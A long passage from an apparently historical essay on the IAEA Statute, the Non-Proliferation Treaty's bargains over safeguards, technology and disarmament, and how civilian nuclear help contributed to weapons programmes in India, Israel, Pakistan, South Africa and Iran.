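| Joins and asks for nothing | No |
| Gives fissile material to the Agency | No, the Agency only verifies the amount delivered |
| Gets a reactor or fuel through the Agency | Yes, but only that project and the plutonium it makes |
| Buys a reactor directly from another state | Only if both states ask |
| Builds a reactor with its own uranium and engineers | Only if it asks |
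| Makes bombs and also gets help from the Agency | Only the project that gets help |

Membership alone imposes few obligations on a state. Fischer says that a member's only legal obligation is to pay its share of the budget. Bechhoefer and Stein add a loose duty to share information the state thinks would be helpful. The United States, which needed no help, could therefore join, fund the Agency and sit on its board without admitting inspectors.

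It also did not have to give anything. Under Article IX, members may offer as much fissile material "as they deem advisable". In the first version of the Statute, the five countries with the most advanced nuclear technology could expect a permanent place on the 23-member Board of Governors whether or not they contributed. Denmark and Iran proposed taking actual contributions into account. South Africa objected that nobody could value contributions fairly, and Denmark and Iran withdrew the idea.

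If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to correct the violation, and must report it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state doesn't comply, the Board can stop the assistance and ask for the material back, and the member states can vote to suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can go further, and any of its five permanent members can veto that.

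The Statute does not define "military purpose". France proposed limiting the term to atomic explosions and the use of radioactive poisons. Under that definition a submarine reactor would have counted as peaceful, and France withdrew the proposal. The Board would have to settle such cases as they came up.

### Objections to inspecting only those who need help

Safeguards took up about half of the conference's debates. Several developing countries compared them to colonialism. The Soviet delegate, Georgy Zarubin, argued that inspection would be meaningful only as part of a ban on atomic weapons, and only if it covered the states that gave help as well as those that received it. Until then, he said, the Agency should ask only for a promise and written reports. His point about fairness was good, but his remedy was poor because a state that meant to break its promise could also falsify its reports.

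Safeguards were meant to be fair from the start. When the United States, Britain and Canada first proposed them publicly in November 1945, they had "reciprocal" safeguards in mind (Fischer 2007).

India made the most detailed case. Its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected to safeguards on natural uranium because they would bind countries that had to import it but not those with their own mines. He also objected to safeguards that extended to each new generation of nuclear material. A country that started its programme with a little help might then never be free of inspectors, even after it had learned to do everything itself. Finally, he objected to a clause that let the Agency decide what happened to the plutonium a reactor made, because in his view it would give "23 gentlemen in Vienna" power over the economies of states that accepted help.

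The United States replied that plutonium had hardly any peaceful use at the time, so if each country kept what its reactors made, stocks of bomb material would build up all over the world. Even if those stocks were fully accounted for, a government could still decide to seize them. The compromise let a state keep, under safeguards, as much plutonium as it could use for research or in reactors it had or was building. It had to deposit the rest with the Agency and could ask for it back when it had a use for it. In practice, states would have had to deposit nearly all their plutonium.

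India also suggested that a state with a military programme should get no help at all, even for civilian work under full inspection. Such help can free the state's own uranium for weapons. Suppose a state has 100 tonnes of uranium and needs 60 for its power reactors, which leaves 40 for bombs. If the Agency supplies the 60 tonnes, inspectors will find all of it in the power reactors, and the state can put all 100 tonnes of its own into weapons. Its bomb programme then has two and a half times as much uranium, and the state has broken no rule.

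Article XII does not address this, because inspectors follow the supplied material rather than all the material the state holds. But India's rule would hardly have affected the superpowers, which were not going to ask for help. It would have hurt states that were starting a weapons programme and still needed civilian supplies.

The conference did make one change towards equal treatment. Thailand proposed a clause letting the Agency inspect any of a state's activities if that state asked. Its delegate appealed to "equality and equity" and wanted safeguards to reach every country in the world. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all supported the change, but none offered to open its own programme to inspection. Other delegates thought the clause naive because they could not imagine a government asking for inspectors, but it later gave the Agency a legal basis for inspections under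 the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### A bank that mostly held promises

The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 to the bank, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. The United States also promised to match what all the other members gave before July 1960. If the Soviet and British pledges were the only others, the match would have added 70 kilograms, and the American share would have been nearly 99 percent of the total.

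This looked generous, but the pledges were a poor guide to how many bombs either side could make. The Soviet Union offered uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, and people assumed that most of the American uranium would also be low-enriched. If both contributions had come out of bomb stocks, a ratio of 100 to 1 would probably have cut the American lead, since by Fischer's figures the United States had only about eleven times as many warheads in 1960.

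The bank did not need to hold much material either. Under Article IX, a donor could keep its contribution in its own stores until the Agency told it where to send it. The Agency could require donors to deliver to it only what was "really necessary" for its operations and research, a phrase the Soviet Union had insisted on. Bechhoefer and Stein wondered where the Agency would put any large stock, and suggested an island, so that the guards could dump the material into the sea if somebody tried to seize it.

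Very little material passed through the Agency. Under one of its first supply agreements, in 1959, Canada provided three tonnes of natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor. Later projects seldom involved large quantities. Mexico and Yugoslavia, which wanted some political distance from the supplier, got power reactors as Agency projects, but the equipment and fuel went straight from the manufacturer to the customer and the Agency's part was a formality. The United States, meanwhile, sent more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries under programmes connected with Atoms for Peace, according to the article in Nuclear Engineering International.

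Suppliers had good reasons to deal directly with customers. Many members of Congress wanted to choose who received American material and didn't want it to pass through an agency with Soviet governors on its board. A direct deal also earned the supplier the customer's gratitude, which was a major aim of such deals during the Cold War.

Recipients also usually got better terms from bilateral agreements. The Statute assumed that donors would renew their offers each year, but a country building a power station needed a fuel supply it could count on for longer. A bilateral agreement lasted at least five years, and the United States bought back the plutonium. The Agency had no use for plutonium and would probably have to charge for its inspections. Some governments might have preferred international inspectors to American ones, but they could ask the Agency to inspect a bilateral deal without using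 the bank.

Demand was also lower than Eisenhower had expected. Commercial nuclear power did not arrive until the 1960s. By then enriched uranium was no longer scarce enough to limit the arms race, so even a heavily used bank would not have slowed it as he wanted. Fischer says in *Looking back*, a short retrospective, that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the Agency, and that none was a near-term prospect when it started work in 1957.

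### What the first inspectors could see

The Agency's first safeguards system, adopted in 1961, covered only reactors that produced less than 100 megawatts of heat. A reactor under that limit could still make enough plutonium for a bomb. Reactors that run on natural uranium make very roughly one gram of plutonium per megawatt of heat per day, so a 40-megawatt reactor running 250 days a year makes about 10 kilograms a year. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six. The Agency extended the rules to larger reactors in 1964, issued a new system in 1965, and expanded that system to cover reprocessing plants in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968.

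Most of the Agency's inspection work came from the bilateral agreements. In 1962 the United States began handing the Agency the inspections it had been doing under those agreements. It also let the Agency inspect a few of its own civilian reactors, which it chose and could withdraw from inspection.

The inspectors worked much like auditors. They took the material a plant had at the start of a period, added what had arrived, subtracted what had left, and compared the result with what was there. This was fairly easy at a research reactor, because the fuel comes in solid pieces that an inspector can count. The inspector could also use the reactor's power records to estimate how much plutonium the used fuel should contain. An operator who wanted to remove fuel, or to make extra plutonium on the side, would have had to falsify several records and make them agree with one another.

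Keeping track of plutonium was much harder at a reprocessing plant, where it is in solution and some of it sticks to the pipes. If a plant handles 1,000 kilograms a year and can measure it to within one percent, its records can be off by 10 kilograms even if nobody has stolen any. Someone could therefore steal six kilograms a year without the loss being distinguishable from measurement error.

Inspectors in the 1960s had no general right to look for plants that a state had not declared. A state could have one reactor under safeguards and another next to it that inspectors never entered. Safeguards also did not cover what people had learned. An engineer who trained on a safeguarded reactor could go to work on a secret one, and no set of accounts would show it. Even when the system worked, inspectors could only report that material was missing. The Agency can withdraw its help, but that matters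 less to a state that already has what it wanted. A review published by the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) goes a little too far in describing the Agency as unable to stop or punish offenders.

### Could an agency have bound the superpowers?

In 1957 Bechhoefer and Stein expected the safeguards to delay new weapons programmes, and perhaps prevent some, but to do little or nothing about the three existing arsenals. This fairly described the design. The Agency gave governments common rules for civilian nuclear trade, and its inspectors came from an international body rather than a rival or patron state.

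The best case for this arrangement is that governments would not have agreed to more. The 1946 plan would have bound everyone, and it failed. In 1954 the Soviet Union rejected even a voluntary pool. If the Statute had required the superpowers to open their weapons plants, neither would have signed, and the trade in reactors would have gone on anyway under whatever conditions each seller chose. The University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* calls the Agency's founding a great success for cooperation in such a tense period. Fischer adds that the two superpowers worked together well inside the Agency after 1963, because by then both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

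The Statute also allowed the Agency to take on universal safeguards whenever the great powers agreed, as Bechhoefer and Stein pointed out. Extending an agency that already had inspectors, rules and a legal basis was easier than creating a new one.

This argument is strong for weapons plants but weaker for civilian reactors, which the superpowers could have opened to inspection without giving up any bombs. The Soviet Union would probably have refused, since it tied inspection of the supplying states to a ban on atomic weapons. But as soon as the Statute came into force, the United States could have used Thailand's clause, without Soviet consent, to put all its civilian reactors under the same inspection it asked of its customers.

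## Did the countries that gave up the bomb obtain restraint from those that kept it?

The IAEA's Statute let a state build bombs as long as it did so without the Agency's help. By the mid-1960s both superpowers wanted to close that gap for every country that did not yet have the bomb. Both had mostly refused to give nuclear weapons to other states, but according to *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (Selezneva, 2025), this policy began to break down around 1960, and the Soviet Union promised to help China get the bomb.

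China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, seems to have convinced Washington to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons even to allies. *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller 2015) uses American archives to compare policy before and after the test. Before it, officials had been fairly relaxed about allies getting the bomb and had promoted a nuclear force that NATO members would run jointly. But if China, a poor country in a region without nuclear weapons, could build a bomb, so could many others, and the United States could no longer expect the spread to stop with its allies. It dropped the joint force and negotiated the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) with the Soviet Union.

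In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical draft treaties to an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* gives the final form of the two promises at their core. Under Article I, nuclear powers may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", or help any state without nuclear weapons to make them. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons may not receive them, make them or seek help in making them. Article IX defines a nuclear power as a state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

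Article I restricts what a nuclear power may do for others but does not limit its own arsenal. The United States keeps bombs on the soil of several NATO allies and argues that this is not a transfer under Article I because it keeps control of them. Russia disputes this, though Alberque (2017), a NATO official, argues that the negotiating record supports the alliance's position.

### What the others asked for in return

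American officials knew that a treaty with only these promises would be hard to sell. In an April 1967 memorandum, the State Department's head of policy planning, Henry Owen, wrote of the other countries' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status" (collected in Burr 2018, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*). A month later Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told the Americans that without a commitment to disarm, it would be difficult to convince non-nuclear states to join.

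The August draft made a small concession to these countries by including an article on peaceful uses. The Americans had wanted to save this article to offer later, but Soviet negotiators persuaded them to include it. Disarmament appeared only in the preamble, which created no duties.

On 19 September Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, proposed to turn both into obligations. He argued that non-nuclear states were giving up certain experiments forever, so it was only fair that they should receive "in return" the technical benefits that others derived from such experiments (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting*, 1967). He wanted the advanced countries to have a "duty" to contribute.

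He asked for less on disarmament because he thought that demanding specific cuts would kill the treaty. No nuclear power could promise to conclude an agreement that also needed its rivals' consent, but each could promise to negotiate in good faith. He called this an "imperfect obligation" because it carried no sanctions. His draft still listed goals for the talks, including an end to nuclear tests and the manufacture of weapons, and it required the nuclear powers to pursue them "with all speed and perseverance".

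The next speaker, Adrian Fisher of the United States, explained his government's plan to deploy a missile defence system. A member of the Mexican delegation later told an American official that the speech had displeased the non-aligned countries, which expected the nuclear powers to go on arming while the treaty restricted everyone else.

Burr's documents show that Fisher and his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, both rejected the Mexican text's "duty" to share technology. The American delegation disliked the phrase "all speed" because it might let other countries accuse the nuclear powers of failing to meet their obligations. Fisher also didn't want a list of measures. Roshchin saw little danger in the article, since "we will be negotiating here for many years". His delegation opposed any mention of verification because an important purpose of the article was "to make points" with non-nuclear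 states.

By November the superpowers had agreed on a new version, which the State Department cabled to its embassies. It dropped the list and the call for speed, extended the duty from the nuclear powers to every party, and referred only to "disarmament" in general. Alva Myrdal of Sweden complained in February 1968 that this was considerably weaker, and got two changes. The final Article VI commits each party to negotiate in good faith on ways to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, for which it sets no date.

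### Four duties of very different kinds

| Duty | Who owes it | What would break it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to get the bomb (Article II) | Non-nuclear states | Making, receiving or seeking help to make one | IAEA inspectors |
| Not to spread it (Article I) | Nuclear powers | Transferring weapons or control, or helping a non-nuclear state make them | No inspectors |
| To share civilian technology (Article IV) | All parties, especially advanced ones | Unclear, since the treaty fixes no amounts or dates | No inspectors |
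| To negotiate disarmament (Article VI) | All parties | Refusing to negotiate in good faith | No inspectors, though review conferences discuss it |

Article III requires the non-nuclear states to back their promise by accepting safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, including anything they built themselves. The Statute had covered only projects that received help. Each state must bring its agreement with the IAEA into force within eighteen months of starting to negotiate it.

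The two promises made in return are much looser. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. States "in a position to do so" must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses elsewhere. A supplier that turns down one customer can always say that it helps others or that the particular plant would be too risky, and either claim would be hard to disprove.

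On paper, Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires more than it appears to. In a 1996 advisory opinion quoted by the former Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev, the International Court of Justice said that states must complete negotiations on nuclear disarmament as well as conduct them. But advisory opinions are not binding, and a government that says it is willing to negotiate can blame others for the lack of results.

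Non-nuclear states never received one promised benefit, access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for large construction works. Castañeda had asked for this access, and Article V promised it at a low price. The American Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, had already told Miki that such devices were no different from the explosives in weapons, and Burr calls the article virtually a dead letter.

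### Was civilian help the price of forbearance?

People often describe the NPT as a "grand bargain", in which most countries gave up the bomb in exchange for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. The political scientist Dane Swango rejects the idea that technology was part of the exchange. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), he holds that the United States was not committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Miller summarises Swango's earlier argument that the superpowers mainly wanted to stop West Germany and India from getting the bomb, and asked every other non-nuclear state to make the same promise so that the treaty would look even-handed.

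The treaty's text gives him some support. Article III forbids parties to supply nuclear material or equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material, but it doesn't require the buyer to have joined the treaty. A country could stay out, avoid inspection of its other plants, and still buy a reactor. If reactors were meant to be offered in exchange for joining, the treaty would probably have restricted their sale to members.

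Stafford and Trager, who use the NPT as a case study for a formal model of such trades, reply that the promise of help was essential to winning over the states that would have to forgo the bomb. In 1958, American intelligence had judged some of the objectors capable of building nuclear weapons within ten years. Stafford and Trager also cite 2020 work by Gibbons, which finds that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining nonproliferation agreements.

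To some extent the two sides are answering different questions. Swango asks what the United States meant to do, while Stafford and Trager ask what other governments needed to hear. Burr's documents mostly support Swango, since American officials discussed the concessions largely as a way to gain support. The documents also show that other governments wanted help and disarmament, but it's less clear that they would have stayed out of the treaty without them. Castañeda, for example, called the August draft "on the whole clearly satisfactory" before he proposed any changes.

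Gibbons's finding is probably the strongest evidence for a trade, though the trade it describes took shape after the treaty was in force. Civilian help gave states little reason to join as long as outsiders could buy the same reactors. It became an inducement once suppliers began to refuse it to states that hadn't accepted the conditions.

Suppliers also became less willing to share technology. According to Burr, the United States worked with European allies to restrict exports of sensitive technology, such as centrifuges for enriching uranium, and the restrictions grew tighter after 1974. Iran and other members have argued that their "inalienable right" includes enrichment and reprocessing. In 1988 the United States confirmed that Japan could reprocess plutonium, while the 2015 agreement with Iran tightly limited the same kind of work. How fully a member can use this right has depended a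 good deal on how much the main suppliers trust it.

Some states may have joined mainly for a benefit that the nuclear powers didn't have to provide. Burr suggests that they saw the treaty as a way to keep their regions free of nuclear weapons. A government that fears its neighbour's bomb more than it wants its own is better off if both sign and accept inspectors. On this view, the non-nuclear states largely benefited from each other's restraint, and the treaty could hold for a long time even if the nuclear powers gave very little.

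Non-nuclear states also kept the right to leave the treaty. Article X lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes a State Department analyst's warning that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" inside the treaty, then leave and quickly acquire weapons. The analyst proposed that the United States maintain a global presence so that vulnerable countries would not feel pressed to make that choice.

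### Inspectors in American reactors

The United States accepted one limit on its own civilian nuclear industry in response to a commercial complaint. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community pointed out that inspectors would interfere with their plants and might expose their trade secrets, while American competitors would face neither problem. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy* describes the complaint as a serious obstacle to the treaty by late that year.

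On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. West Germany and Japan stressed in public how important these offers were, so the offers helped to win members.

The agreement that put the American offer into effect in December 1980 requires very little of the United States. The United States decides which facilities are eligible. It can take a facility off the list if it becomes associated with national security work, and it can move nuclear material from a listed facility to an unlisted one. It accepts no limit on how it uses the material. Transferring plutonium to a bomb programme could therefore be legal in the United States, whereas in Japan it would violate the NPT.

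The weapons plants and military stockpiles stayed outside inspection, and in practice so did most of the civilian industry. The first American list had more than 200 eligible facilities. In early 1981 the Agency chose two power reactors and one fuel factory for full inspection, or about 1.5 percent of the list. The main reason was cost, since the United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear states together, and inspecting them all would have doubled the safeguards budget. Australia and other non-nuclear states settled for full inspection of plants that were technically advanced or commercially sensitive. This was sensible, because more inspections would have cost a lot and still left the United States free to make bombs.

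In September 1993 President Bill Clinton went further and said that the United States would place material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. The Agency then began to safeguard highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge and plutonium at Hanford, both old centres of the weapons programme. These safeguards covered part of the military stock, but only the part the United States had decided it could do without.

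### What happened to the arsenals

When the NPT opened for signature in July 1968, the American stockpile had just passed its peak, but the Soviet one was still growing. By the mid-1980s the two countries together had more than 60,000 warheads. For most of the Cold War both also put more and more warheads on long-range missiles. At an early review conference, held after the superpowers signed the SALT II arms agreement in 1979, most participants thought the nuclear powers had not adequately fulfilled Article VI, according to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*.

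The decline began in the late 1980s. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to about 6,000. By 2018, Burr writes, the American and Russian arsenals were 85 percent below Cold War levels, which would leave about 9,000 warheads from a peak of 60,000.

Article VI calls for this kind of agreement, but it probably doesn't explain much of the decline. For the treaty's first fifteen years or so, the arsenals grew despite complaints from non-nuclear states. The cuts came when relations between Washington and Moscow improved, and each side agreed to reduce its arsenal in exchange for reductions by the other. This was ordinary arms control between rivals of similar strength. The non-nuclear states had no weapons to trade and took no part in those talks.

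The non-nuclear states had one good opportunity to press their case. Article X of the NPT required the parties to decide, twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, whether to extend it for a limited time or indefinitely. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and in a companion decision they called for a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Diplomats finished the test ban treaty on time, but the United States Senate refused to ratify it. By then the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let the NPT lapse.

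Burr links their disappointment to growing support for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which a United Nations conference adopted in July 2017. The nuclear powers have criticised the treaty and have not joined it.

New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that at the NPT review conference that spring, Russia and China regretted that the United States had not negotiated a successor. The American delegation criticised China's nuclear build-up and proposed talks among several nuclear powers. China's delegate replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its special responsibility onto others. This revived the argument over who should move first, which had helped to defeat the 1946 plan, this time with China as the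 country that was behind.

The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. An important reason was a dispute over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it, while Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Even if they had agreed on that sentence, the document would have brought little disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball describe how the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The last version asked them only for "constructive dialogue", which might later help arms control talks.

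### Do others hold back because the powerful disarm?

A rough way to check is to compare the size of the superpowers' arsenals with how other countries behaved. If those countries' willingness to forgo the bomb depended heavily on disarmament, more of them should have sought it while the arsenals grew, and fewer while they shrank. But more than a hundred countries joined the NPT before the big reductions began. Although India set off its first nuclear explosion in 1974, while the arsenals were growing, Pakistan and North Korea first tested in 1998 and 2006, when the arsenals had been shrinking for years.

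This evidence is weak because there are only a few cases and the end of the Cold War changed many other things at the same time. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal around 1990, just as the superpowers began to cut theirs, but it also faced fewer threats on its borders and was about to change its system of government. Pakistan and North Korea might have built their bombs under almost any American policy.

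Governments' statements aren't conclusive either. India refused to sign because the treaty left the imbalance between nuclear and non-nuclear states in place, and it found even Mexico's amendments too weak. But it also had a hostile neighbour that had just tested a bomb. Miller lists several reasons one country's bomb can make another want its own, including fear of a rival, envy of its prestige, and the discovery that a poor country can build one. India had all three after 1964, and an American promise to destroy a few thousand warheads wouldn't have removed any of them.

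American nuclear disarmament could even have given some allies more reason to want a bomb of their own, by making them doubt the American guarantee of their security. West Germany and Japan relied on American nuclear weapons for protection, and Stafford and Trager count such guarantees among the reasons so few states have built the bomb. Fisher told allied diplomats in 1967 that Washington would have great difficulty supporting the abolition of nuclear weapons before general disarmament.

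## Did civilian nuclear help spread the bomb?

Civilian nuclear help contributed to the spread of the bomb, most clearly in India. Elsewhere, the most important foreign help came mostly from outside Atoms for Peace. The Soviet Union helped China, France helped Israel and China helped Pakistan, in each case with technology much closer to a weapon than anything the United States offered its civilian customers. American help was largely training, small research reactors and fuel, and its effect is harder to measure.

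### How a civilian programme can serve a military one

Civilian nuclear help can spread the bomb most directly by supplying the material for one. Some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium (HEU), and used reactor fuel contains plutonium. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract HEU from fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its research reactors. The Gulf War ended the attempt before Iraq had a bomb.

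Civilian equipment can also be used for weapons work. A reactor that makes neutrons for experiments also makes plutonium, and a shielded laboratory for handling medical isotopes can be used to practise reprocessing.

Trained people matter because a lot of nuclear engineering can't be learned from documents. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, gives the example of centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it. Their cylinders turn at about 300 metres per second, and inexperienced engineers often struggle to stop them from crashing. Between 1981 and 1991, Iraq failed with several enrichment methods before settling on one that used electromagnets.

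A civilian programme can also provide cover for a weapons programme. A state with power reactors has an innocent explanation for wanting an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and the NPT recognises its right to peaceful nuclear technology. But foreign intelligence agencies watch power programmes closely.

Finally, a civilian programme makes it cheaper to start a weapons programme later, even if nobody planned to build weapons when the help arrived. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller quotes the physicist John Holdren, who feared that this could be "an irresistible temptation" for a state that would not have built a bomb from scratch. A nuclear industry might also lobby for the bomb to increase its budget and prestige, but it can lobby against one too. After North Korea's 2006 test, Japanese nuclear officials opposed even considering nuclear weapons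 because they worried about their reprocessing plans.

Inspectors have some hold over material and equipment, but almost none over trained people or a government's later decision to use them.

### India's reactor from Canada

In 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor under the Colombo Plan, an aid scheme that Commonwealth countries had set up for Asia. The reactor ran on natural uranium and produced 40 megawatts of heat. It needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The United States sold India about 20 tons of it. The reactor started up in 1960 under the name CIRUS, short for Canada India Reactor, United States.

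India promised Canada to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and made the United States a similar promise about the heavy water. Neither deal provided for inspections. The IAEA did not exist yet, but the United States was already writing inspection rights into its agreements with other countries, so it could have asked for them from India.

The choice of reactor made the lack of inspections more serious. India had its own uranium and soon made its own fuel, so no supplier could stop the reactor by withholding fuel. A reactor of this size can make enough plutonium for at least one bomb a year.

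Indian engineers then built a reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, and finished it in 1964. American help mattered here too. The United States had published the chemical process, an American company helped with the design, and more than a thousand Indians trained at American nuclear facilities before 1974.

In 1970 the United States told India that it would regard a nuclear explosion of any kind as a breach of the promise about the heavy water, and Canada, the other supplier, gave a similar warning the next year. India did not accept this reading. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device under the desert in Rajasthan, using plutonium from CIRUS, and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

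This excuse was weak but not absurd at the time. The promises of 1956 did not define "peaceful", and the IAEA's founders had failed to agree on what counted as a military purpose. The NPT, which India had refused to join, even promised its members access to peaceful nuclear explosions. A supplier that wanted to rule out an Indian bomb should have explicitly banned nuclear explosions for any purpose.

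The Canadian reactor made the plutonium, and the American heavy water allowed the reactor to run. India provided the reprocessing plant, the design of the device and most of the fuel. It could probably have eventually built such a reactor on its own, since it later designed a larger one, Dhruva, which started up in 1985. Judging by that date, foreign help seems to have brought the Indian bomb forward by something like a decade. This is a rough guess, because if Canada had refused, India might have worked faster or bought a reactor from another supplier.

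### Israel, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran

In the other cases American civilian help is easier to separate from the help that led towards a bomb.

| Country | American civilian help | Other foreign help | Source of the bomb material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Small research reactor, under inspection | France: large reactor, reprocessing plant, weapon design | Plutonium from the French reactor |
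| Pakistan | Small research reactor, training | China: HEU, enrichment technology, weapon design | Mainly its own enrichment plant, built from stolen European designs |
| South Africa | Research reactor, HEU fuel, training | Much smaller | Its own enrichment plant |
| Iran | Research reactor, HEU fuel, training | Pakistan and China: enrichment and reprocessing technology | No bomb, but its own enrichment plants |

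In 1958 Israel's nuclear programme consisted of an atomic energy commission and a small American research reactor at Nahal Soreq. According to Kroenig, France then built a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, handed over a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israelis observe French nuclear tests. By 1967 Israel had assembled its first weapon. Norway sold heavy water for Dimona after Israel promised to use it peacefully, and Israel told the United States that the site was peaceful. The programme was civilian mostly in name. France knew it was helping to build a bomb, and American training or the Nahal Soreq reactor can't have mattered nearly as much as Dimona.

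Pakistan received a small American research reactor in the 1960s and a power reactor from Canada, both under safeguards. The power reactor began operating in December 1972, eleven months after Pakistan launched its weapons programme. The decisive technology came through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked in the Netherlands for a supplier to a European enrichment company and took centrifuge designs home. China then provided highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986, and Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was working. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990.

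Khan had learned about centrifuges through a job at a civilian company, so civilian nuclear energy did contribute a good deal to Pakistan's bomb, though Atoms for Peace contributed much less.

South Africa is a harder case to judge. The United States supplied a research reactor and its fuel under safeguards, and trained South African scientists. The bomb material came from an enrichment plant that South Africa designed itself, not from the reactor. South Africa had justified the plant as part of its nuclear energy programme, and American intelligence mostly underestimated the weapons programme behind it. Training in the United States probably saved South African engineers some time, but nobody can say how much.

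In 1967 the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor in Tehran and several kilograms of HEU to fuel it. It also trained Iranian nuclear engineers before the 1979 revolution. Iran's enrichment programme came later, with centrifuge technology from Khan's network and some help from China. Iran then used the American reactor as cover in 2010, when it began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent and said it needed the material to fuel the reactor.

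A 2007 American intelligence estimate, which Kroenig cites, gave 2009 as the earliest date Iran could have a bomb. Iran still had none in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its enrichment plants. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent at the time. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, and at the end of 2025 inspectors still could not verify where this uranium was.

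### The American uranium abroad

The United States exported much more bomb material than the history of any one reactor suggests. In 1993 American officials estimated that 17,500 kilograms of American HEU were still in other countries. At 25 kilograms per bomb, the figure the IAEA uses, that would be enough for about 700 weapons if all of it were weapons-grade and easy to extract. But much of it was less enriched or was inside used fuel so radioactive that a thief would have struggled to handle it.

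The officials could verify the location of only 1,160 of the 17,500 kilograms, according to a 2011 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The United States had sold or leased the material without keeping the right, or the records, to confirm where all of it was, so the rest was not necessarily missing. Most of the material had gone to allies such as West Germany and France.

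The United States stopped taking back used highly enriched uranium (HEU) fuel in 1988 and resumed in 1996. In 2004 the Energy Department's Inspector General found that the resumed programme covered about 5,200 kilograms and would probably recover only half of that. The department was making no effort to recover the remaining 12,300 kilograms, which were outside the programme.

No state is known to have made a bomb from this material, but for several decades the United States relied on its customers to guard it and not misuse it. In 1978 the United States started a programme to convert research reactors to fuel below 20 percent enrichment, which a bomb-maker would have to enrich further. Many reactors worked well on such fuel, so the United States could have provided much of the same scientific benefit with less risk. However, some of the conversions needed dense fuels that engineers had not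 yet developed in the 1950s.

### How suppliers changed their terms after India's test

Canada cut off nuclear help to India within days of the test and ended it permanently in 1976. Suppliers in general had a larger problem, because India had broken no treaty and had used the kind of help that many of them were still selling.

In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada began meeting in London to agree on common terms for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The guidelines they published in 1978 required buyers to rule out any nuclear explosive device, which addressed India's excuse that its explosion was peaceful. The guidelines also called for IAEA safeguards on exports, physical protection of nuclear material, and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Because the group was separate from the NPT,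 it could include France, which had not joined the treaty.

The group's members still sold to customers that kept other plants closed to inspectors. In 1978 the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of the buyer's nuclear facilities, including those the buyer had built itself. The rest of the group adopted this condition in 1992, eighteen years after India's test, although the gap was evident from the IAEA's Statute.

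In the 1970s Washington also objected to, and put pressure on, deals to export enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. All five buyers had said the technology was for a nuclear energy programme. Miller finds that the United States succeeded at least partly in every case, either by preventing the export or by getting stronger safeguards.

The United States also tried restraint. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing at home, partly in the hope that other countries would forgo it too. France, Britain and Japan went ahead with their plans. They were heavily committed to reprocessing and had less uranium than the United States, so losing it as a partner gave them no reason to stop.

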